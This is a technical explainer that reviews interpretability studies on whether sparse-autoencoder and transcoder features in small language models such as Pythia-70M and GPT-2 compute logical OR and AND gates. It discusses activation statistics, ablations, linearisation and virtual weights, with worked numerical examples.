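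The penalty could therefore cause some of the difference between "young" and the other two words, but probably not all of it, since the output feature itself was weaker on "young". The penalty can also remove a weak or rare input completely, so there may be a fourth or fifth word that the equation doesn't show.

### "Said" without a quotation

The study's other main example, also in layer 1, has a negative weight:

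$$g_{505} = 0.68\, f_{\text{said}} - 0.21\, f_{\text{said after a quotation}}$$

The first input is active on "said" and similar words in many contexts. The second is active on them when they come shortly after a quotation. Output 505 is active on "said" when no quotation comes before it. Riggs and colleagues describe the computation as A AND NOT B, and compare it to using a set of all fruits and a set of yellow fruits to find the fruits that aren't yellow.

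The weights alone don't produce that result. When both inputs have strength 1, turning on the second lowers the output only from 0.68 to 0.47, about 69% of its original value. To cancel the first input completely, the second would have to be about 3.2 times as strong. A threshold between 0.47 and 0.68 would also produce the result, but the fitted function doesn't have one.

The activations may compensate for the small negative weight. According to the study, the first input's strong activations almost always occur where no quotation precedes the word. If this feature is already weak after a quotation, the weight could be enough to remove what is left. But in that case, the input feature has already made most of the distinction, and the MLP only sharpens it.

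Tokens where only one input is active can support an OR reading, but A AND NOT B is only a meaningful claim if A and B are sometimes active together, because those are the tokens where B has to suppress the output. The study doesn't give a count of those tokens with the strengths of both inputs, which would have been a direct check on the fitted equation.

It does give better evidence for what the second input means. When Riggs and colleagues removed the quotation mark from a text, this feature's activation on "says" fell by 5.1, to zero. The test shows that the input feature depends on the quotation mark, but not that output 505 depends on the input feature.

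### Correlation and the missing ablation

A fitted map like this one describes which activations occur together. The study describes its work as correlational and names causal tests as a next step. Another attempt to link SAE features, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, similarly warns that its graphs refine a pattern of correlations and aren't a separate finding.

When the study removed the "former" feature in one example, the model's score for the next word "Soviet" fell by 5.5 logits. (Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 5.5 divides the odds of that word by about 245.) So the model uses the "former" feature, but the effect on "Soviet" might not pass through output 30 at all, because the feature stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. Testing the OR would require removing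 "former", "old" or "young" and measuring output 30 itself, which Riggs and colleagues didn't do.

An appendix to the study gives a reason to take this gap seriously. Riggs and colleagues repeated the linear fit on attention layers, again using only the features at the current token, although attention can also draw on every earlier token. With 200 tokens and about 20 active features at each, attention at the last position has access to around 4,000 active features, but the fit used only about 20 of them. Many attention features still seemed predictable, which they found "weird".

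There are several possible explanations. Attention may often read mostly from its own position, or the current token may correlate with the earlier text that attention reads. The loss may also be small because the features are rare, especially as the study didn't normalise it in this case. Under the last two explanations, the fit succeeds without finding the inputs that attention used. This could also happen with the MLP, but it is less likely because an MLP can't read from other positions.

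The reader who asked about the loss difference also asked for several basic measurements:

- how many features were active per token in each SAE and in the linear model;
- how much worse Pythia's next-token predictions became when the SAEs or the linear map replaced its own activations;
- how many tokens the losses were based on, and whether these were separate from the training data.

The post partly answers the first request, since it mentions in passing that about 20 features are active per token. The second measurement would show whether the dictionaries and the map keep the information the model needs. A small squared error doesn't guarantee this, because an MLP's output may contain small components that matter a lot for prediction.

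Held-out text matters because the map is large. The feature numbers go above 3,000, so each output feature had more than 3,000 possible inputs. If an output is active on only a few hundred training tokens, a fit with that many free weights can find chance connections. The L1 penalty reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Chance is an unlikely explanation for output 30, because the three words are related in meaning and the output was active on all of them. Chance is a bigger concern for the percentages in the table of linear features.

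### Do the three inputs ever fire together?

The study doesn't report how often the "former", "old" and "young" features are active at the same token. If each feature fired only on its own word, they would never be active together, but they may also fire on other tokens. Attention in the model's first layer could copy information about "old" to the next word, and SAE features often activate weakly outside their main meaning. For future work, Riggs and colleagues suggest plotting which features are active together.

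The fitted equation implies that the inputs' effects add when two are active, but if the inputs are exclusive, no token in the data tests this. The squared error involves pairs of inputs only through the average of their product, $E[f_i f_j]$, which is zero if they are never active together. Each weight then depends only on its own input, as in the formula above, so three separate regressions, one for each word, would give the same 0.26, 0.23 and 0.10.

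As with any exclusive inputs, the fit can't identify the type of gate. Output 30 passed as linear, but this shows only that its response to each word is roughly proportional to that word's feature, not that the layer adds the responses.

On one reading of the result, the gate doesn't matter, because "former" and "old" never occur at the same token and the model doesn't need a rule for combining them. "Weighted logical OR" is then a fair summary of how the output behaves on real text. On another reading, the word "computes" implies more than a list of three words that activate a feature. The second reading seems better for predicting what the layer will do when someone switches on two inputs at once.

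### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the "former, old, young" result in Pythia-70M or any other model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M's MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, so it wouldn't be hard to attempt a replication by looking for the same output feature in this second set of dictionaries.

The closest related findings haven't been tested either. Balcells and colleagues report that some features can be expressed as "quasi-boolean combinations" of features in the previous layer, but they too start from activation statistics. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an early-stage project on Pythia-70M, has a feature that is active in news articles about companies or countries. Its strongest inputs include features for business words, country names and news outlet names. This looks like an OR, but the feature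 belongs to an attention layer, and the project didn't ablate its inputs.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger check on the linearity claim in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs before and after the MLP in three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and used the models' real MLPs instead of a learned substitute. To compute output features from input features, they applied the first SAE's decoder, then the MLP, then the second SAE's encoder. At a given token, they changed the strength of one active input feature, kept the others fixed, and recorded how one output feature responded.

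In a sample of 10,000 such responses, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were flat up to a certain point and then linear, usually with a jump between the two parts, and 2% fitted neither description. In the largest model, where the median input activation was 2.5, input activations were also reduced by 1. The slope at the starting point predicted the size of the change almost exactly in 97.7% of cases.

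These figures support the general idea that MLPs often act linearly on SAE features, and they don't depend on a loss cut-off. However, they don't directly confirm the 2023 percentages. Farnik and colleagues trained their SAEs with a penalty that favours sparse connections between the two dictionaries, and they found noticeably fewer straight lines with ordinary SAEs. They also tested linearity one token at a time, so the slope may differ between tokens, whereas Riggs and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all tokens.

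The difference matters for an OR because changing one input at a time can't tell an OR from a sum. For inputs between 0 and 1, consider the OR identity with the AND written as a product:

$$g = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

If $x_2$ is fixed, this is a straight line in $x_1$ with slope $1 - x_2$, which is 1 when the second input is off and 0 when it is fully on. An MLP that computed this OR would count as linear for both inputs at every token. Detecting the OR would require comparing the slope for "former" when "old" is off with the slope when "old" is on.

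## Can activation statistics find ORs across a whole model?

Riggs and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer of a small model. Counting how often two features fire together is simpler, and it takes little enough compute to cover every pair of adjacent layers in a larger model. Balcells and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They used public SAEs with 24,576 features at each layer, for a total of about 300,000 features and more than 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers.

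They ran 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, through the model. They counted a feature as active if it reached at least 20% of its maximum activation, measured on 17.5 million tokens. Using the same absolute cut-off for every feature would have made little sense, because the maxima differ widely. But a relative cut-off depends on the feature's single highest activation. If a feature normally peaks at 10, its cut-off is 2. One unusual token at 50 raises the cut-off to 10, which excludes almost all of the feature's ordinary activations.

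The activations come from the input of each layer, so both attention and the MLP act between one dictionary and the next. The MLP therefore may not be what computes an OR between two of these dictionaries.

### Sufficiency and necessity

For an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $d$ in the next layer, let $N_u$ and $N_d$ be the numbers of tokens where each is active, and $N_{ud}$ the number where both are. Two of the study's measures are conditional probabilities:

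$$\text{sufficiency} = P(d \mid u) = \frac{N_{ud}}{N_u} \qquad\quad \text{necessity} = P(u \mid d) = \frac{N_{ud}}{N_d}$$

Sufficiency is how often a downstream feature $d$ fires when an upstream feature $u$ does. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ both have a sufficiency of 1, then each implies $d$ in the data, so "$u_1$ or $u_2$" implies $d$, which suggests an OR. Necessity is how often the upstream feature fires when the downstream one does. If both upstream features have a necessity of 1, then $d$ implies "$u_1$ and $u_2$", which suggests an AND.

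Balcells and colleagues looked for downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbours that scored at least 0.999. They give these examples:

| Suggested gate | Upstream features | Downstream feature |
|---|---|---|
| OR | organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | the term "Life" |
| OR | current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | the term "currently" |
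| AND | places in the Baltic region; place names, especially in Estonia | Estonia |
| AND | animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" | lamb |

GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions by summarising the tokens that activated each feature most strongly, and some of its summaries are wrong. For example, it described one feature as "padding or cushioning" when the feature was simply active on the words "pad" and "pads".

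The descriptions of the two "Life" inputs are probably misleading too. Both features belong to layer 0, where the input stream holds only the embeddings of the token and its position. No attention has happened yet, so these features can't distinguish an insurance company from a stadium. But they can distinguish "Life" with a space in front from "Life" without one, because GPT-2 has a separate token for each. "MetLife" and "Half-Life" have no space before "Life". The two inputs are therefore probably two spellings of one word, and the downstream feature responds to both. This would still be an OR with exclusive inputs, but a much simpler one than the descriptions suggest.

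Small errors can add up when a gate has many inputs. If two features each have a necessity of 0.99, both are active on at least 98% of the output's firings. Balcells and colleagues warn that accuracy falls quickly as the number of neighbours grows. This is less of a problem for an OR of exclusive inputs, because its failure rate is an average of its inputs' failure rates. If every input has a sufficiency of 0.999, the whole OR does too.

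### The missing measure

Sufficiency shows that each input implies the output, but an OR also requires the output to be off when all the inputs are off. The invented counts below show why that matters, with features A and B as the inputs and X and Y as two possible outputs.

| Active inputs | Tokens | X active | Y active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| B only | 400 | 400 | 400 |
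| A and B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| neither | 998,600 | 0 | 12,600 |
| total | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 14,000 |

A is active at 1,000 tokens and B at 500, and outputs X and Y both fire at all of those tokens. The sufficiency of each input for each output is therefore 1, so a search by sufficiency can't distinguish X from Y. X is an OR of A and B, but Y fires mostly when neither is active, so it might be an OR with dozens of other inputs, or a general feature that includes A and B as special cases.

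The missing measure is the share of the output's firings at which at least one listed input is active. Call it coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = P(u_1 \text{ or } u_2 \mid d) = \frac{\text{tokens with } d \text{ and at least one input active}}{N_d}$$

Coverage is 1,400/1,400 = 100% for X and 1,400/14,000 = 10% for Y.

The study doesn't report coverage for its ORs, but the necessities of the two inputs put bounds on it. Coverage equals the sum of the two necessities minus the share of output firings where both inputs are active, so it lies between the larger necessity and the sum. For Y, the necessities are 7.1% for A and 3.6% for B, so coverage is at most 10.7%, which is low enough to reject the OR without any new counts. When the bounds are too wide to decide, one more pass over the text gives the exact coverage. This pass only needs to check candidates that already have high sufficiency, rather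 than all of the about 7 trillion combinations of two inputs and an output per layer.

For the "Life" feature, coverage would show whether only the two spellings activate it or whether tokens such as "life" and "LIFE" do too. The evidence for an AND is also incomplete. High necessity shows that the Estonia feature fires only when both of its inputs do, but not that it always fires when they do.

High sufficiency can also rule out an exclusive OR (XOR) when the inputs overlap. In the third row of the table, if X were an XOR, it would be off at the 100 tokens where both inputs are active, and B's sufficiency would fall to 80%. This test can't tell an OR from an XOR for inputs that are never active together, such as the two spellings of "Life".

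Coverage has weaknesses of its own. An input at 15% of its maximum counts as off, so if the output is at 30% of its maximum at the same token, the firing counts as uncovered even if that input caused it. Adding inputs to the list also never lowers coverage, so a long enough list of narrow features can cover almost any output.

Rare features pose a problem for all these measures. An upstream feature that fires at fewer than 1,000 tokens can reach 0.999 only with a perfect record, and even a record of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true sufficiency of about 94%. Balcells and colleagues say that correlations may be spurious when two features fire together fewer than about ten times. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens. For Pearson correlation, the usual measure of linear association, increasing the sample to 100 million tokens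 changed the scores the researchers could calculate by an average of only 0.00019, although most of the scores are close to zero.

### Features carried forward in the residual stream

A pair of features could have perfect sufficiency and coverage even if the layer computed nothing, because the residual stream carries information forward by default. Suppose the stream contains a single direction for "currently", and the first dictionary happens to divide its uses between two features with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. The next dictionary has one feature for all of them. If the layer adds nothing relevant, the next SAE's encoder reads the same stream as before and computes

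$$f_{\text{out}} = \text{ReLU}\big(f_1\,(w \cdot d_1) + f_2\,(w \cdot d_2) - b\big)$$

where $w$ is the direction that the encoder reads and $b$ is its threshold. This is the one-neuron OR gate, but the neuron belongs to the SAE. If both overlaps are 0.9, the threshold is 1, and each input fires at strength 5, either input alone gives an output of 3.5. The counts would show a perfect OR that no part of GPT-2 had computed.

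Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as carried into the next layer if its Pearson correlation with some feature there was at least 0.95, a cut-off they chose by comparing pairs of feature descriptions by hand. A feature for "panic", for example, persists from layer 0 to layer 5. More than half of the features at each layer have no such match, and the share rises to 80% in later layers.

This test misses a feature that one dictionary has split in two. For rare features that are either on or off, the Pearson correlation is roughly the square root of sufficiency times necessity. If each half of "currently" has a sufficiency of 1 and accounts for half of the output's firings, each correlation is only about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. For a correlation of 0.95, one input would have to account for about 90% of the firings. The output would therefore look new to its layer, and the study finds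 its gates among new features.

There is some evidence that splitting and merging are common. Balcells and colleagues looked for features that had disappeared by projecting the next SAE's reconstruction error onto their directions, and saw no sign of them. If that SAE had only failed to represent the features, they should have shown up in its error. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the features may have split or merged with others.

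Using one dictionary for all layers removes some of the ambiguity, because a feature then keeps its identity from layer to layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs, mainly on Pythia models, and expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Individual features were active at several layers over many tokens, but at any single token a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. In larger models, features stayed on across more layers. The result makes simple copying look less common, but it may partly reflect the method. In the main experiments, the SAE kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature could drop out of the top 32 while its direction was still in the residual stream.

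A more direct check is to take the MLP's contribution out. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) defines the change that an MLP makes to a feature by encoding the stream after the layer twice, once as it is and once without the MLP's output $m$:

$$\Delta z = E(r) - E(r - m)$$

Here $r$ is the stream after the layer and $E$ is the SAE's encoder. If the "currently" feature had an activation of 4.0 with the MLP's output and 3.9 without it, the MLP would have contributed almost nothing, and the OR would have to come from somewhere else. An MLP that only caps the sum would change the feature just at tokens where both inputs are active, so averaging over all tokens could hide the change. The SAE was also not trained on streams without the MLP's output, so its activations on them may be unreliable.

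### The ablation check

To find out whether their correlations reflect causes, Balcells and colleagues removed single upstream features and measured the effect on the next layer. For each pair of features, they

1. ran a batch of text through the model, and stored the downstream feature's activations and the upstream SAE's reconstruction error;
2. ran the same text again, encoded the stream with the upstream SAE and set the upstream feature to zero;
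3. decoded the remaining features, added the stored error back, and passed the result to the next layer;
4. took the absolute value of the average change in the downstream feature.

Adding the error back means that the two runs differ only in the removed feature, and not in whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

They couldn't test 6 billion pairs this way, so they took a sample for each similarity measure. They divided the scores into ten ranges and sampled ten pairs per range for each of the 11 steps between layers, for a total of 1,100 pairs per measure. The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures: Pearson correlation, sufficiency, necessity and Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is). The trend was weakest for Jaccard. They conclude that their links often point to causal relationships but that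 readers should treat the graph primarily as correlational.

That seems right, and the check is even weaker for ORs. It tested randomly sampled pairs and removed one feature at a time, so no trial removed both inputs of a gate. Balcells and colleagues point out that a redundant input would therefore appear to have no causal effect. This wouldn't be a problem for the two spellings of "Life", because they never occur at the same token.

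The check also doesn't distinguish a computed feature from a carried one. Removing a feature from the stream also removes the copy that would have reached the next dictionary unchanged. The "panic" feature should therefore show a large effect even if layers 0 to 4 do nothing to it. Effect sizes are also hard to compare, because the study measures them as raw changes in activation. Halving a feature that normally fires at 40 produces a measured effect four times as large as switching off one that fires at 5.

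### Matching features across layers since 2025

Newer methods try to identify where a feature comes from, often without counting activations. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compared feature directions in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. For each feature after a layer, they looked for the most similar direction in each of the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A good match only in the earlier stream suggests the layer carried the feature forward, and a good match only in the MLP output suggests the MLP created it. If both match, the MLP probably modified an existing feature.

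This would help to separate ORs that an MLP computes from those that it merely passes on, but it wouldn't identify the inputs. An MLP can write its result in a direction unrelated to the directions of its inputs. If it did so for "former, old or young", the method would trace the output feature to the MLP but find no link to any of the three words. Balcells and colleagues also tried comparing directions and found it less useful on its own than their activation statistics.

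Laptev and colleagues also removed a feature's matched predecessors one at a time, at layers 6, 12 and 18. The feature lost less of its activation when other predecessors were also active. Both a capped OR and a plain sum would behave this way, but the size of the drop would differ. With two equal contributions, removing one would halve a sum but leave a capped OR unchanged. The predecessors were often versions of the same feature in different parts of the layer, rather than different inputs like "former" and "old".

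Removing a whole group of features at once avoids the problem of redundant inputs. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their correlation across the tokens of a prompt was above 0.9, and then extracted connected groups. Removing the group for China on a prompt about its capital changed the model's top answer from "Beijing" to "Madrid". Removing one country's group and amplifying another's produced the second country's answer 96% of the time. The success rate was 75% for words in translation tasks and 48% for verbs.

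These causal results are much stronger than those from the single-feature ablations, but removing a whole group can't distinguish an OR from an AND, because both switch off when all their inputs are gone. The links inside a group are also weak evidence of a gate. In a short prompt, two features that are each active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, however strongly each one activates and whether or not one affects the other.

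Another approach is to remove information carried over from an earlier layer before training the SAE. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) predicted a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's with a linear map plus a constant, and trained the later SAE only on what the map couldn't predict. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs recovered less of the raw activations than ordinary ones, but they preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received activations from an unmodified run. A feature that the residual stream copies would mostly vanish from the later dictionary. Many genuine ORs might vanish too, because a linear map can predict an OR of inputs that never occur together if those inputs can be read linearly from the earlier layer.

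In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead trained each layer's features to predict the next layer's features. They tested eight models, including GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 Large, they followed chains in which a speech feature splits into content and attribution, and others in which attribution features merge. An OR would appear as a merge in such a chain, but training that rewards predictable links may also favour dictionaries in which features merge neatly. Kaneko and colleagues caution that their measures of correspondence partly overlap with the training objective.

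Their main measure is also poorly suited to finding ORs, because it tracks each feature's outgoing connections rather than its incoming ones. It multiplies one layer's decoder weights by the next layer's encoder weights, a form of virtual weight, and calculates the share of each upstream feature's total connection strength that goes to its five strongest targets. In GPT-2 small, the share was about 50%, compared with 21% for ordinary SAEs. But ten upstream features could each send nearly all their strength to the same target, which could be an OR of ten inputs, and still score almost perfectly. Counting a target's inputs requires starting from the target and dividing its incoming strength among its sources.

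## What do the weights reveal about an output feature's inputs?

Activation counts depend on the text that researchers run through the model. Because the weights are the same for every text, researchers could in principle use them to list every input that can switch an output feature on, including inputs too rare to appear in a sample. The MLP between the inputs and the output feature makes this difficult.

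Suppose an SAE reads the MLP's output along the direction $w$, with threshold $b$. Before the SAE's ReLU, the output feature's score is

$$p(x) = \sum_n c_n\,\sigma(a_n \cdot x + b_n) - b \qquad \text{with} \qquad c_n = w \cdot o_n$$

Here $a_n$, $b_n$ and $o_n$ are the input weights, bias and output weights of neuron $n$. (The MLP's output bias only shifts $b$.) If one neuron had a large $c_n$ and the rest had zero, we could multiply its input weights by each input feature's direction and read off a gate. But SAE features usually depend on a large share of the neurons, and every neuron has its own threshold, so whether "old" raises the score depends on which neurons the rest of the residual stream has already turned on. Multiplying $W_{\text{out}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}$ and ignoring $\sigma$ would treat every neuron as on at every token.

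### Linearisation

Linearisation replaces the MLP by its gradient at one token:

$$v = \nabla_x\, p = \sum_n c_n\,\sigma'(a_n \cdot x + b_n)\,a_n$$

With a ReLU, $\sigma'$ is 1 for the neurons that are on and 0 for the others, so $v$ is a weighted sum of the input weights of the neurons that are on at that token. Since $v$ is a direction in the residual stream, its dot product with an input feature's direction estimates how much the score would rise if that feature's strength rose by 1. Its dot product with a token's embedding estimates how much the token itself contributes. Computing this for the whole vocabulary gives a ranked list of tokens, which researchers call a de-embedding.

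The estimate holds only near the chosen token, so it can miss some of an OR's inputs. The three circuits below all output 1 when either feature has strength 1.5 and the other is off. The slopes are for a token where $f_1$ is 1.5 and $f_2$ is 0.

| Circuit | Formula | Slope for $f_1$ | Slope for $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared neuron | $\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 0.5)$ | 1 | 1 |
| separate neurons | $\text{ReLU}(f_1 - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(f_2 - 0.5)$ | 1 | 0 |
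| capped sum | $\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2) - \text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ | 0 | 0 |

Only the shared neuron gives the right list of inputs. With separate neurons, the second input is missing from the list because its neuron is off. With the capped sum, even the feature causing the output has a slope of zero, because the output is already at its cap. A GELU would turn these zeros into small numbers, but the problem would remain. A researcher who wants all the members of an OR therefore has to linearise at several tokens, including some where the output is only moderately active.

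### Case studies in one- and two-layer models

In early 2024, researchers tried linearisation on five SAE features in two small language models, one with a single layer and one with two. Both models had a 512-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 neurons per MLP, and each SAE had 16,384 features. The researchers did the work in a two-week sprint and chose the features fairly arbitrarily, but they reported every case they started.

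The first feature, in the one-layer model, seemed to fire only on the token `('`, which opens a list of strings in Python code. The de-embedding ranked `('` highest, as expected, but also gave a high score to the Hindi character ह. When the researchers put that character in a prompt, the feature responded, though less strongly than to `('`, as measured before the SAE's bias and ReLU. The top activating examples did not show this, presumably because Hindi is rare in the web text and Python code searched.

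The feature behaves as an OR of two unrelated tokens, and it isn't clear why. A chance similarity between their embeddings doesn't seem to explain it, because other tokens were closer to `('` than ह was and didn't trigger the feature. The response to ह could be an accident of superposition that nothing later in the model uses. Even so, anyone who described the feature from its top examples would have predicted the wrong output on Hindi text.

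High-scoring tokens didn't always affect the feature. For the same feature, the token "Illustration" ranked first for one attention head but had no apparent effect in test prompts. Low scores were unreliable too. Another feature fired on "is" in phrases such as "it is", and more strongly after punctuation. The full stop ranked only 9,097th in the vocabulary for the attention head that seemed to respond to punctuation, but adding one before "It is" raised the feature's activation from 1.820 to 1.903. The word fragment "stitial", which ranked near the top for that head, did increase the activation, which was 1.521 for "stitial it is" compared with 1.390 for "then it is".

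A third feature fired on `'t`, the end of "don't" and "won't". Its de-embedding also included "wont", "didnt" and "not", and the feature fired weakly on misspellings such as "dont". It looks like a soft OR over ways of writing a negation, with `'t` as the dominant input.

Linearisation and ablation gave different results for attention. On one example, the linearised contribution from attention was only 0.34, excluding the attention bias and the start-of-text marker. When the researchers used resample ablation, replacing the attention output with the one from a prompt where the feature was off, the feature's activation changed by 1.12. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, since the first compares attention with nothing and the second compares it with attention on other text. The researchers considered the ablation more reliable. A plausible reason for the gap is that replacing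 the whole attention output can push neurons across their thresholds, which a gradient at the original point does not capture.

They also measured how well the gradient applied at tokens other than the one where they had calculated it. They took the direction $v$ from a token where the `'t` feature fired strongly and added it to the MLP's input at the last word of five prompts, each consisting of "The quick brown fox" and one more word. If the MLP were linear, the score would rise by the same amount each time.

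| Last word | Score before | Rise after adding $v$ | Similarity to the gradient at "doesn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 2.89 | 0.77 |
| test | −0.95 | 3.41 | 0.79 |
| eat | −0.64 | 4.36 | 0.84 |
| will | 1.11 | 5.05 | 0.91 |
| dont | 2.52 | 6.11 | 0.96 |

The rise more than doubles from the first row to the last. The last column gives the cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity follows the same pattern and is highest at words that already activate the feature.

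For a feature in the two-layer model, the drop was much steeper. The gradients at the 24 highest-scoring examples had an average similarity of 0.70 with one another, but only 0.11 with those at the 24 lowest-scoring examples. A single averaged direction may therefore describe the feature reasonably well where it fires, but not elsewhere. This is a problem for studying an OR, because finding the inputs that would switch the feature on requires looking at tokens where it is off.

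The gradient also depends on how researchers treat layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the MLP. They can hold its scale constant or differentiate through it, and differentiating removes the part of the gradient that is parallel to the residual stream. In a small model, one token's embedding can make up much of the stream, so differentiating may remove the component that matters. For "testing" in the table, it reduced the similarity from 0.77 to 0.32. For the "it is" feature, however, differentiating gave results that agreed well with ablations, while holding the scale constant failed completely. The researchers recommended the constant scale, but their results show that neither choice is reliable for every feature.

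### Dense connections between layers

In the two-layer model, the researchers also expressed a feature after the second MLP in terms of features after the first. This feature fires on the quotation mark before a value in a Python dictionary, such as the one before "John" in `{'name': 'John'}`. They linearised the second MLP, then multiplied the resulting direction by the decoder direction of each of the 16,384 earlier features.

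The researchers had hoped for a short list, but 512 earlier features had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, so they concluded that the connections were dense. The count alone is weak evidence of this, because about 750 features would be that far from the mean by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution, as they roughly would for random directions. Some of the 512 are probably real inputs and many are probably accidental overlaps, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which are which.

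The top of the list was more informative. The strongest earlier feature fired on much the same quotation marks as the later one, though often at quite different strengths. Another strong input fired on `="`, which introduces a value in HTML and also appeared among the later feature's weaker activating examples. The later feature may therefore be an OR over ways to introduce a value, in Python or in HTML, but the researchers didn't test this by ablating the two inputs.

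### Transcoders and virtual weights

Much of the trouble with linearisation comes from the sum over neurons. Transcoders avoid it by replacing the MLP with a wider network in which each feature is a single neuron. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give each feature $j$ an encoder vector $e_j$, which reads the MLP's input, and a decoder vector $d_j$, which writes to its output:

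$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j) \qquad\qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

An L1 penalty keeps most of the activations $z_j$ at zero, as in an SAE. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, replacing an MLP with a transcoder harmed the model's predictions no more than using an SAE of similar sparsity did.

Now suppose that every earlier MLP has a transcoder too. The residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers have written, so $x = \sum_i z_i d_i + r$, where $i$ runs over all the earlier features and $r$ contains the rest: the token's embedding, the attention outputs, constants and the transcoders' errors. Substituting this into the ReLU of feature $j$ gives

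$$z_j = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + e_j \cdot r + b_j\Big)$$

The contribution of earlier feature $i$ is its activation $z_i$ multiplied by $d_i \cdot e_j$. This second factor is the virtual weight between the two features, $V_{ij}$. It doesn't depend on the text. (This assumes a constant scale for layer normalisation.)

The only nonlinearity is now the output feature's ReLU, so the feature is a one-neuron gate with a known bias. The same calculation works if the inputs are SAE features of the residual stream, because they also have decoder directions. One could re-examine "former, old, young" this way by training a transcoder on the second layer of Pythia-70M, looking for a feature that is active on all three words, and taking the dot product of its encoder vector with each of the three input directions.

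Dunefsky and colleagues motivate the method with a similar problem. An intervention on one text may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too. In GPT-2 small, they found a case where the weights may answer such a question. A transcoder feature in layer 6 had particularly strong virtual weights from two layer 0 features. The top tokens for one were endings such as "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz", and for the other they were "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Johnston". They concluded that the layer 6 feature responds to surnames in general.

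This is a candidate OR read directly from the weights. The researchers were trying to explain another feature, in layer 8, without seeing any of the text that activated it. The surname feature and others for years, brackets and semicolons led them to guess that the layer 8 feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text, which confirmed the guess. This supports their reading of the surname feature only indirectly, since they didn't report testing whether each kind of surname is enough to activate it.

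All of this describes the transcoder, whose features may not match the MLP's own computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports mixed results on whether they do.

### Reading an OR from a list of weights

As with any one-neuron gate, the weights alone don't show which inputs are enough to activate the output. For example, take an output feature with a bias of −1.5 and three inputs, and suppose for now that the rest of the stream contributes nothing.

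| Input | Virtual weight | Usual strength | Contribution | Output when alone | Strength needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.75 |

A and B are members of the OR because either one overcomes the bias. B has a smaller weight than A but a larger effect. C is not a member at its usual strength, although it has a positive weight and adds 0.8 to the output when A or B is present. The last column is the negative of the bias divided by the weight, which is the strength an input must exceed to switch the output on by itself. For C, this is almost twice its usual strength.

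To find candidates, a researcher should rank inputs by weight times usual strength and keep those whose product exceeds the threshold. This requires data on each feature's activation range, but no examples of the features active together, which are hard to collect for rare inputs.

The rest of the stream can change which inputs turn the output on. If the surrounding text contributes +1.0 through attention, the effective bias is −0.5, and C becomes a third member of the OR, with an output of 0.3. If it contributes −1.5, the effective bias is −3.0. No input is then enough alone, but any two are, so the same weights compute a majority vote. A strong negative input, D, with a weight of −1.8 and a strength of 3, would contribute −5.4 and switch the output off even if A, B and C were all active. The gate would then be (A OR B) AND NOT D, and a researcher who looked only at the positive weights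 would miss the NOT D term.

The transcoder feature's output also has no cap. When A and B are both active at their usual strengths, the output is 4.0, more than three times its value for either alone. If the real MLP caps the sum, the transcoder needs a second feature to subtract the excess, as in the two-neuron OR. The weights into one feature can therefore show which inputs might be members, but the response to several members at once depends on how the dictionary's features combine.

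### Large weights between unrelated features

Real lists have many more than three entries because superposition gives almost every pair of features a nonzero virtual weight. Suppose that 24,576 earlier features have random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. A typical accidental weight is then $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. About 70 unrelated features will have a weight above 0.1, and the largest is likely to be about 0.14, so the weight alone would not distinguish a genuine connection of 0.1 from an accidental one.

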